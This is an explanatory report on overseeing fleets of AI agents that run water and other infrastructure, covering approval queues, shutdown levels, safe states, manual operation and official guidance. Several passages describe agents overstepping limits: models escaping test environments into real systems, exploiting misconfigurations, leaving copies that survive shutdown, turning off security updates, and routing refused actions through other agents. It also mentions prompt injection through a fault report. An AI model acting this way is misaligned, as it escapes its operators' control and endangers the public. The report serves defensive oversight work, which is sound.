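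An operator therefore has to test the network as it will run, with the same models, connections and limits. It cannot test everything, since fifty agents already form 1,225 pairs. STPA can help it choose the cases that matter, such as agents that share a reservoir or a power supply. The tests should include late messages, repeated messages, a stuck sensor and an agent that stops responding. They should also cover recovery, because AWS's server management system failed again while catching up.

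The results apply only to the combination of versions that the operator tested, so a change to the pump manufacturer's agent would call for new tests. Reid and colleagues point out that controls are no longer within a single organization's reach once its agents deal with other organizations' agents. The utility can still use its contract to require notice of changes to the manufacturer's agent, and it can order parts by phone until it has repeated the tests.

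## Human approval, shutdown and manual operation

A person must approve or reject each action that a policy engine holds for review, and a large fleet can send more of these requests than a control room can handle.

### How many reviewers a fleet needs

Suppose a large utility runs 500 agents that each take 40 actions an hour, or 20,000 in total. If 2 percent of these actions need approval, reviewers receive 400 requests an hour. At three minutes per request, one reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so the utility needs 20 reviewers working without a break. If 10 percent need approval, it needs 100 reviewers.

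*reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share needing approval × minutes per review ÷ 60*

This counts control room seats, not employees. Filling 20 seats around the clock takes 84 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for vacations and sick leave.

Even at 2 percent, 20 reviewers would be too few, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers who are always busy can never clear a queue once it forms. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and reviews of varying length, gives an average wait of a little over two minutes with 21 reviewers and about eight seconds with 25.

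The queueing formula also assumes that requests are independent of each other, in which case the hourly number would rarely exceed 460. In an emergency, a single cause makes many agents request approval at once. If a storm raises the share of actions that need approval from 2 to 10 percent for an hour, the agents send 2,000 requests. The 25 reviewers handle 500 of them, leaving a backlog of 1,500, so a new request waits three hours. After the storm, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 100 requests an hour, so they need 15 hours to catch up.

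### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars use specialized driving AI rather than language-model agents, but they too can request confirmation when uncertain.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally request a check before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but the outage also caused a spike in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers so long that the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride and videos of several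 stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. That experience was of little use in predicting how they would work with a large fleet in a large outage. Waymo does not report how many requests its staff received, how long the cars waited or how many stalled.

Some stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A water utility would have the same problem if a burst main led forty agents to send separate requests. Its software should group these requests so that one reviewer can see the whole zone and decide in what order to act.

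Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet more information about regional outages so that cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests for human checks, but it also removes some of those checks in the same conditions that had prompted them. Whether that makes the cars safer depends on how often the checks had corrected a wrong decision, which Waymo does not disclose.

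An operator can also prepare for a surge by deciding which requests to postpone. If 1,500 of the 2,000 requests during the storm concern spare parts, energy savings and other routine work, the agents can hold them until the next day. The 25 reviewers can then handle the remaining 500 within the hour. Approvals should also expire. A pump agent that asked at 6 p.m. to lower the pressure in a zone should check the zone again before doing so at 9 p.m.

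### Which actions deserve approval

The number of approval requests depends mostly on which actions the operator chooses to send to a person. The most important factors in that choice are how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm possible** | The agent acts, and staff check a sample later. Example: moving a routine inspection to another day | The agent acts within a cap. Example: ordering a $200 part |
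| **Serious harm possible** | The agent acts and alerts a supervisor, who can reverse the action before harm occurs. Example: lowering the pressure in a zone by a small step | A person approves the action first. Example: draining a reservoir |

Changes to alarm limits also belong in the bottom right cell, because a pump may fail before anyone notices that a limit is wrong.

Actions too urgent for a three-minute review, such as stopping a motor that is about to burn out, should stay with conventional equipment that follows a rule people approved in advance.

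Small actions can also add up. An agent with a cap of $2,000 per order could spend $19,000 in ten orders of $1,900, and fifty agents could each make a pressure change that is harmless alone. The operator has to count such actions across the fleet and over time, and ask for approval when the total passes a limit.

Reviewers can save time by approving plans instead of single steps. For example, a supervisor can approve tomorrow's maintenance plan once instead of approving thirty crew bookings. The plan must state its limits, such as which stations the crews may visit, so that the policy engine can hold any booking outside them. A mistake in the plan affects all thirty bookings, so the supervisor should spend more than three minutes reviewing it.

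The operator may also not need an agent for the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity center (ACSC) advises organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value tasks. A scheduled script that reads fifty meters and records the readings in a table does not choose its own actions, so reviewers have no decisions to judge.

### Why reviewers approve too much

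An approval is worth little if the reviewer agrees without really checking. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But a person who has just approved fifty harmless requests has little reason to expect that the next one is harmful.

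A 2005 experiment on visual search shows how strong this effect can be. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent, because they gave up looking sooner, even though the tools were no better hidden. Reading an agent's request is a different task, so the exact figures won't apply, but harmful requests will usually be even rarer than 1 in 100.

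A reviewer who handles 20 requests an hour sees 160 in an eight-hour shift. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees one about every six shifts and may not learn whether they caught it. The utility can test reviewers by planting about three fake harmful requests per shift that cannot reach any equipment. If staff catch 45 of 60 planted requests, they are missing a quarter of them. Seeing harmful requests more often may also help reviewers stay alert, although the planted ones take up a little of their time.

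Time pressure makes rubber-stamping worse. The 25 reviewers in the storm could keep up with 2,000 requests an hour by spending 45 seconds on each instead of three minutes. A manager who watched only the length of the queue would see no problem, so the utility should record how long each review takes and how often reviewers refuse, and compare busy hours with quiet ones.

If the approval screen shows only the pump agent's summary, "bearing worn, recommend stopping pump", a human reviewer can judge whether the summary makes sense but not whether the bearing is worn. The screen should also show vibration readings taken directly from the sensor and what else depends on that pump.

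Another AI system can sort approval requests before people review them. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports this testimony and a warning from US agencies against relying on AI monitors alone. A utility could let an AI system put the most worrying requests at the top of the queue and have people review a random sample of those it ranks as harmless.

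### Four levels of stopping

Approval comes before an action, but staff also need ways to stop an agent that is already doing harm, including options short of switching off everything. agent-axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, an unsigned handbook, lists several, such as freezing one tool or requiring approval for its use. It warns that without such options, an incident turns into "an argument about who is allowed to shut something down."

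*FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a 90-day campaign in which the FBI urges security teams to settle who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. Under the October guidance that Johnson describes, executives at AI companies should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. A utility may be unable to reach an executive at 3 a.m., so it could let anyone on shift stop an agent but allow only a named manager to restart it.

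People on shift also need to know that they will not be blamed for halting the agents over a false alarm. Suppose halting the pump agents costs $20,000 in overtime, and a real fault would cost $1 million if the agents kept running. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 2 percent. Staff who expect blame for an unnecessary halt will wait until they are nearly certain of a fault.

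#### Pause one task

The least disruptive option is to pause a single task while the agent's other work continues. Before pausing, the agent should finish or undo its current step. If the scheduling agent has canceled one crew's booking but not yet booked a replacement, an immediate pause leaves a station with no crew.

A paused task may also hold a lock on a pressure zone or a reservation for reservoir water, which prevents other agents from using that zone or water. If the utility releases the lock, the paused agent must check the zone again before it resumes.

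Pausing an agent's task does not pause the physical process it controls. Suppose an agent has started pumps that add 500 cubic meters of water an hour to a city's reservoir at night, when the city uses 200 an hour. The reservoir can hold 10,000 cubic meters and already contains 9,400. If staff pause the agent but leave the pumps running, the reservoir will be full in two hours. The pause screen should show that deadline next to the button.

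#### Remove a permission

If the pump agents start choosing dangerous speeds, the utility can withdraw their permission to change speeds but let them keep monitoring for worn bearings. The pumps stay at their last settings, which may be dangerous, so a conventional controller or a person has to set safe speeds at the same time.

An agent that is refused an action may try it repeatedly or ask another agent to do it. Staff should therefore remove the permission from every agent that could take the same action, and tell the original agent that its task has ended. If they require approval instead, they must also check that reviewers can handle the extra requests.

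Reco, a security vendor, says that removing an agent's credential is typically the fastest and most precise way to cut it off, but warns that open sessions can survive the removal. Staff should therefore confirm at the pump controller that it now refuses the agent's commands. Disabling the whole connection is more certain, but it also cuts off everyone else who uses the connection, including engineers who may need it to repair the damage.

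#### Quarantine a class of agents

When several agents fail in the same way, the utility can use its configuration records to find and quarantine every agent with the same model version or instructions. Quarantined agents cannot act or send messages, but the utility keeps their memory and logs for investigators.

Other agents may be waiting for an answer from a quarantined agent, or may already have acted on its last message. If a pump agent reported a healthy bearing before it was quarantined, the scheduling agent should treat that report as doubtful, not just out of date. Each waiting agent also needs a time limit, after which it hands the task to a person.

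If 30 of the 50 stations use the faulty instructions, 30 pumps need another controller. Unless the danger is immediate, staff should transfer one pressure zone at a time and confirm that each is stable before starting the next.

#### Halt the fleet

A full halt is for when staff cannot tell which agents to trust, such as after an intruder has entered the control plane. The stop command then needs to bypass the control plane, where the intruder could block or reverse it. Each station could have a separate switch that disconnects the agents from the pump controller.

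Shutting down the fleet stops every unfinished action where it is. The utility then needs a list of these actions from the systems that received the commands, such as the work-order system and the valve controllers, because the agents' own records may be wrong or unavailable.

Halting software does not always leave the equipment it controls in a safe state. Waymo's cars had to find a place to park before they could safely stop, and if the company had switched off the driving software, they would have stayed in the street. A fleet halt therefore needs a final action for each kind of equipment, and something that can still carry it out.

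Operators can also make the halt automatic. Each pump controller is sent a signal from the control room every 30 seconds and returns to a fixed speed if several signals fail to arrive. This works even when the network is down, but it adds a common-mode failure, because one broken transmitter would change the speed of fifty pumps at once. The controllers should therefore change speed slowly and begin the change at slightly different times.

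### When stopping is dangerous

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a process can remain without doing harm. For a factory press, the safe state is usually off. But much of critical infrastructure has to keep running, so the safe state has to be defined separately for each kind of equipment.

| Equipment | What can happen if it simply stops | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Pump with a failing bearing, backup available | Pressure dips briefly | Off, once the backup is running |
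| Only pump that supplies a zone | Customers lose water, and dirty water can enter leaking pipes | A fixed, moderate speed |
| Driverless car | It blocks traffic and emergency vehicles | Parked out of the way |
| Power plant | The grid loses supply and may disconnect customers | Steady output until others can replace it |
| Cooling pump at a nuclear reactor | The fuel overheats, because it gives off heat even after shutdown | Running, on backup power if necessary |

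A safe state can also become unsafe over time. A pump left at a fixed speed may meet demand overnight but not at 7 a.m., when people shower. For each station, the utility should record how long the fallback setting remains safe and who has to act before that time runs out.

Two safety goals can also conflict. Stopping the only pump in a zone protects the pump but puts the zone's water supply at risk. During a fire, the utility may prefer to run the pump until it breaks. Staff should decide this beforehand, because an agent, a reviewer and a temperature switch could otherwise each respond differently.

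### Safety equipment that works without the agents

Simple protective devices can keep a process within limits while nobody is in control of it. A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, and a float switch stops the pumps when a reservoir is full. Both work the same way whether the agents have failed, been hacked or been stopped by staff.

Devices such as float switches protect against an agent's mistake only if they are independent of the agent. A float switch that gets its reading from the agent's level sensor fails when that sensor does. A device may also fail when the utility needs it if an agent can change its settings over the network, so staff should have to change those settings at the device itself.

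Protective devices can break without anyone noticing, because they do nothing most of the time. A float switch that fails on average once in 50 years will be broken about 1 percent of the time if staff test it every year, and about 5 percent of the time if they test it every five years. With yearly tests, an agent that overfills the reservoir once a year would cause a flood about once a century, if the two faults have separate causes.

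These devices, such as relief valves, prevent the worst outcomes, but they don't run the service. People have to take that work back, including deciding which neighborhood gets water when there is too little for everyone.

### Manual operation

Manual controls helped Ukrainian power companies recover from a cyberattack in December 2015 that did not involve AI agents. The attackers opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do so because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them.

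The water utility can calculate whether it could do the same. Suppose it has five crews and each needs half an hour per station, including the drive. The crews can reach ten stations in the first hour and all 50 in five hours. If 20 stations need attention within an hour, the utility must find five more crews or install simple local controllers at ten of those stations. It should repeat the calculation whenever it cuts staff whose work agents have taken over.

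Having enough people is not sufficient, because staff lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work through which people learn how a process behaves, and leaves them the unusual cases, which require the most skill. An operator who has only monitored the system for two years may have to take over when the equipment is already malfunctioning.

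Research on pilots suggests that people lose the thinking skills needed for manual operation before the physical ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even those who rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. A dispatcher who remembers how to close a valve may likewise no longer know which one to close.

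Operators should therefore practise making decisions as well as operating the switches. Each operator could run one pressure zone without agents for one shift a month, planning the pump schedule and diagnosing faults from raw readings. The agents can continue in shadow mode so that the operator can compare decisions afterwards. This reduces efficiency somewhat, and customers will sometimes get a slightly worse schedule than the agents would have produced.

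#### What different drills can test

A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident, is an inexpensive way to check whether they know who decides. In-Q-Tel (2026), an American nonprofit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about an AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes two exercises on AI security incidents. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure organizations that use AI in their operations tested a draft of a shared response plan.

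A live drill can reveal problems that a discussion cannot, such as a valve that no longer turns. On a quiet day, the utility could halt the agents in one pressure zone without warning the shift and measure how long people take to stabilize it. It should keep the agents ready to resume control if pressure falls too far. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, reports similar advice from a trade group of infrastructure operators, which described recent technology outages as a preview of worse to come.

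The utility also has to test the approval queue with as many requests as a real emergency would bring. Software can send reviewers 2,000 simulated requests in an hour, based on records from the last storm, while the real agents wait or work with reduced authority. A drill with 100 requests would probably go well but show very little about how reviewers would cope in an emergency.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

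In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes advice on what to do when an agent goes beyond its instructions. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI, following the US government's current terminology. That summer, AI models from several companies had escaped from test environments and broken into real organizations' systems.

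The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions without instruction and thereby breaking the limits or security measures its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages. The right-hand column shows how the water utility could apply each practice.

| Stage | Practice | At the water utility |
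|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit what agents can reach, and build ways to cut them off quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and personnel readiness | Define levels of severity, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Raise an alarm when an agent contacts a system it has never used |
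| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Plant a harmless violation and see whether the monitor reports it |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Copy a quarantined agent's memory before deleting anything |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Use the lowest level of stopping that ends the danger, and put the equipment in a safe state |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the gap that the agent used, then restart one zone at a time |
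| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Call the pump manufacturer if the agent has tampered with its ordering site |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Keep the right contacts ready, including for reports that the law requires |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Tell other utilities that use the same product |

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An agent trying to solve a problem can therefore use an unlocked account that an ordinary program would never detect. The agencies also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels and looking for places where an agent could leave instructions or copies of itself that survive a shutdown. For the pump agents, this could mean checking shared notes, scheduled tasks and work orders before a restart.

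Organizations should write a control policy that sets responses to defined situations, and have software enforce it automatically. Before relying on the controls, they should test them by having both people and AI systems attack them. The agencies would use AI attackers only where actions beyond the test's scope could not harm critical systems. A utility should therefore run tests with AI attackers on a digital twin or a disconnected pump station.

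The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the document says they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organization that uses these systems to adopt the practices. Most of the advice suits a utility, but a few parts need changes. The agencies recommend single-use computing environments where possible. A utility can create a new one for each scheduling task, but it can't replace its pumps and valves after each use. Ending a test also rarely endangers anyone outside it, but stopping an agent that runs pumps could interrupt a hospital's water supply.

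The definition of a control incident also leaves out much of what can go wrong. The agencies give an agent that moves physical equipment without authorization as an example of a control incident, but they exclude an agent that obeys a malicious instruction planted in a fault report, because they count this as an instructed action. Waymo's stalled cars would probably not qualify either, since they waited for confirmation as the company intended. An operator that prepared only for agents that break their limits would have no plan for a fleet that blocks the streets while following its instructions.

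NIST is also working on these other cases. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separate attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse or malfunction, and list operational failures in critical infrastructure under malfunction. They presented this at a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update to its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Until that work is done, a utility should agree with its vendor on who may stop a hosted agent, who answers the phone at night, and how quickly the vendor must hand over its logs.

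## What official guidance and standards ask for

Government agencies have published advice on most of these controls, but little of it binds the companies that run power or water systems. A utility can use it as a checklist or write parts of it into vendor contracts. The most detailed document on agents deals mainly with ordinary IT, while the main one on AI in operational technology (OT) covers agents in much less detail.

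### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from across the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes, shown here with their examples.

| Risk class | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
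| Design and configuration | The setup is weak from the start | A support agent relies on old permissions, and an attacker moves from it to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximize uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning and handing over tasks until resources run short, then accept each other's invented results |
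| Accountability | Nobody can find out why something happened | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs do not show which one made the mistake |

Security teams know the first two classes from conventional software. The structural class comes closest to the problems of a fleet, but it covers interactions among agents and tools. The list has no obvious place for a failure in which fifty identical pump agents all miss the same fault without communicating.

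The agencies recommend more than 100 practices, grouped by stage. The design practices are mainly for developers, though operators can use them when choosing a product. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and agents should rank their instructions so that text from a tool cannot override the operator's orders. People need ways to interrupt tasks, approve decisions and reverse results. An agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to move on to riskier work by itself.

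The agencies recommend testing agents during development at several levels of autonomy, both alone and alongside other agents. They also recommend an approved list of tools and versions. Tool descriptions should avoid persuasive language, because agents more often choose tools that are described persuasively.

At deployment, the operator should start with narrow access and widen it gradually, keep high-risk agents separate, and give every agent explicit rules about what it must not do. It should also define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. A second agent can check each new task against policy before the first agent starts it.

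Once an agent is running, operators should monitor its internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and compare its current goals with an approved specification. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require a person's approval for high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions count as high-impact.

The agencies do not rank these practices, so the list is hard for a water authority with one employee to use. Some of the practices also need adapting. The agencies recommend that agents stop and call a person by default when a situation is uncertain, but that is the wrong default for an agent controlling the only pump in a zone. Their recommendation that agents keep working at reduced capacity when some functions fail suits a pump better.

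The agencies also recommend STPA, which may be their most useful advice for fleets. STPA is the method that revealed the conflict between the two agents sharing a reservoir.

### Only low-risk tasks?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense, where they support "mission-critical capabilities."

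The two statements are partly compatible, since an agent can do low-risk work even at a water utility, such as rescheduling a routine inspection. But it is hard to see how a mission-critical task could also be low-risk. The guidance also includes a procedure for high-stakes actions, which requires approval from several agents and a person. An operator that strictly followed the low-risk advice would never need this procedure.

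The advice is probably meant to be temporary. In their conclusion, the agencies describe low-risk tasks as the place to begin and call for caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But they don't define "low-risk" or explain how an operator could tell that standards have matured. For example, the guidance doesn't settle whether Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which changes the settings of a live mobile network, is low-risk. The company could say it is because a mistake would usually mean slow connections at a Christmas market, but a critic could point out that people also use the network for emergency calls.

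A utility can make the advice workable by applying it to individual actions instead of whole agents. A pump agent could then read sensors and book crews without approval, but would need approval to drain a reservoir. The utility would still have to add up the effects of small actions across the fleet, and the guidance has no rule for such totals.

British advice has since remained cautious. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that in August the country's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to run agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), oversee them and tightly control their access.

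### The principles for operational technology

The Five Eyes guidance concerns agents in IT environments and refers readers to CISA's earlier *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for OT. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, wrote that document. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It covers machine learning in general, including language models and agents.

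The agencies make their firmest statement about language models in the guidance's table of risks. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or a flood. The wording stops short of a ban, and the agencies do not list which decisions count as safety decisions.

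Stopping an overheating motor is a safety decision and should be left to a temperature switch, while choosing which crew repairs it the next day usually is not a safety decision. A pump agent's decision about whether a vibration reading should trigger an alarm is harder to classify, because a missed alarm could lead to a burst pipe. A utility could ask what would happen if the agent were wrong and nobody noticed. If someone could get hurt before another device or person stepped in, the utility should treat the decision as a safety decision.

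CISA and its partners also describe where AI typically sits in an industrial network, using the Purdue model, which arranges systems in levels from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the equipment network. A language-model agent that changes pump speeds would be unusual because it would reach from the business levels down to the pump controller at level 1.

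The agencies prefer designs in which the equipment network pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access to that network. This works well for an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that adjusts pumps needs a way to get commands into the network. The utility would have to build a separate, narrow path for those commands or have a person enter them.

They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This does not rule out systems such as Swissgrid's Optimizer, which activates reserve power without prior approval. Where AI does help control equipment, they advise operators to set thresholds at which the equipment returns to conventional automation or manual operation.

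Several other recommendations match problems that operators of agents face:

- Keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that depends on them.
- Record a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a backup.
- Log the AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.
- Compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.
- Negotiate contracts under which vendors disclose AI features and let the operator disable them.

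The document is voluntary and has almost nothing on how agents affect each other. It mentions that tighter coupling can lead to cascading failures but recommends no test for them.

### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative aims to speed up adoption as well as make agents secure.

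So far, the initiative has mostly collected views. Its request for comments on agent security drew more than 500 responses, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). NIST also planned listening sessions on what holds back adoption in health care, financial services and education. The planned sessions did not include power, water, transport or telecommunications, so their results may contain little about agents that move equipment.

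NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalog of more than 1,000 security controls, to AI by writing overlays. US federal agencies have to use this catalog, and many companies choose to. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, explains how to apply them, and can change their wording or fill in values that the catalog leaves open. Separate overlays would cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, organizations that use single agents, and organizations that use several agents together.

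The agent overlays do not exist yet, even as drafts. NIST's January outline (2026) puts them in the last of five volumes. The first two volumes were due as public drafts by the end of June 2026, and the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources." But on October 20, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still offered only the January outline for predictive AI, so the first drafts seem to be late, and the agent volume could be too.

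The January outline shows how the agent volume may look. One of its two example uses is a system that analyzes sensor data, predicts failures and creates work orders, much like the water utility's pump and scheduling agents. Its 11 sample controls include a configuration baseline and an analysis of what each change would affect. NIST proposed new explanations for all 11 controls and, for one, a value that the catalog leaves open. It did not change the wording of any requirement.

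The outline also assumes that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact. NIST reserves "high" for severe or catastrophic effects, which could include the loss of a city's water supply. A utility facing that risk would have to start from the stricter set of controls and work out for itself how to adapt those the outline doesn't cover. NIST says it will reconsider the assumption.

Fleets could fall between NIST's two agent overlays, one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines a multi-agent system as several agents that cooperate toward complex goals. Two agents with conflicting goals, such as low energy costs and high pressure, are not cooperating in any ordinary sense. Fifty pump agents that never communicate do not fit the definition either, and applying the single-agent overlay to each of them would not address a wrong limit that they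 all share. NIST could fix this by adding a use case for many copies of one agent that are administered together.

In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the harm, with comments open until December 18. Common names for attacks will help operators compare incidents, but the draft is not a list of controls they can adopt.

### Singapore and Australia

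Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and not specific to infrastructure. Its four parts are limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

In the framework's first part, an organization chooses suitable tasks by considering factors such as how much error a task can tolerate and whether the agent's actions are reversible. It then limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy. The framework also recommends testing agents individually and together, and rolling them out gradually. It is less restrictive than the Five Eyes guidance because it helps an organization decide whether a task is suitable, without confining agents to low-risk work from the start. But it doesn't cover physical equipment, so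 an infrastructure operator would have to add those rules, such as what a pump should do when its agent stops.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI in government. The addendum groups 25 new criteria under eight statements, which cover governance, memory, approvals, data flows between agents, the choice of models, evaluation, tools and monitoring. An existing statement on decommissioning also applies, and the agency's guidance for it includes kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state.

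The guidance is unusual in addressing agent memory. Government agencies should define what an agent may store, how long it keeps the information and when to delete it, and should record where the information came from. The aim is to protect privacy, but the same records would help a water utility find out when a pump agent stored a false reading.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency expects agents to move from experiments to active use, including in high-volume public services. It suggests a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs on its own while people monitor it and step in when needed. The Australian Signals Directorate would confine agents to low-risk tasks and require approval before any high-impact action. An organization could follow both by supervising routine work and approving the rest in advance. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote its addendum for government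 agencies, so it does not directly apply to a private power company.

### The industrial standard IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. Different parts apply to operators, system installers and product manufacturers. The series is voluntary, but a contract or regulator can make parts of it compulsory. The current edition of the main part for operators dates from 2024, and the requirements for whole systems date from 2013. Neither includes requirements specifically for AI agents.

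The central idea of the ISA/IEC 62443 standards is to divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and to control the connections between them, called conduits. A water utility could put each pumping station in its own zone and the scheduling agent in the business network. The conduit between them might carry vibration readings out of the station and only approved speed changes into it. Someone who took over the scheduling agent could still not use it to send other commands to a pump.

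The standard also defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual violations, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Agents are hard to place on this scale because they usually have no hostile intent but can still exploit misconfigurations. An operator could therefore protect the boundary around a capable agent as if a skilled attacker were inside.

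Some requirements suit agents well as written. A system must be able to identify software processes as well as people, check data that controls the physical process, and put its outputs in a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. At the highest security level, it must also support approval by two people for actions with a serious impact on the process. Meeting these requirements would not reveal that a model has become worse at recognizing failing bearings.

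### What each document covers

For IEC 62443, "required" means that an operator or product must have the feature in order to conform, at least at some security levels. The Australian row is based on the addendum's summary of best practice.

| Document | Configuration baseline | Agent registry | Staged release | Runtime checks | Interaction between agents | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
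| Five Eyes guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, by level of access and autonomy | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| OT principles | Recommended | Recommended, as an inventory of AI components | Recommended, from test systems to live ones | Recommended | Absent | Recommended, with a return to conventional or manual control |
| Australian addendum | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
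| IEC 62443 | Required, for system settings | Required, for components in general | Absent | Required, for access and input | Absent | Required, as a safe output state after an attack |

The table omits NIST's agent overlays because there is no text to compare. NERC's CIP-010, which is binding, requires a baseline configuration for certain grid computers, but that baseline leaves out most of what shapes an agent's behavior.

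The guidance covers fleets less fully than the table suggests. The Five Eyes guidance recommends gradually giving an agent more access and autonomy, and the OT principles recommend moving from test systems to live ones. Neither recommends sending a change to five of fifty agents before the rest, a step that would have limited the CrowdStrike failure. The recommendations on interaction cover communication and handoffs, but not the combined effect of many agents that each act within their limits.

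### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organizations should handle agents' security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. Agents run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same attacks as other software. NIST adds that many organizations already use SP 800-53 and have the staff and procedures to apply and assess its controls. A utility that had to run a second framework for agents would need two sets of audits for the same pump system, and there could be gaps between the two frameworks.

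The October 2026 practices on agent incidents also follow this approach. NIST, NSA and CISA link them to specific parts of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a utility can add them to its existing response plan.

The argument for separate rules is that agents break assumptions built into the old ones. According to NIST's 2025 concept paper on the overlays, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, AI systems "introduce different security challenges than traditional software." The Five Eyes agencies also acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and that existing threat lists may miss some attacks unique to agents.

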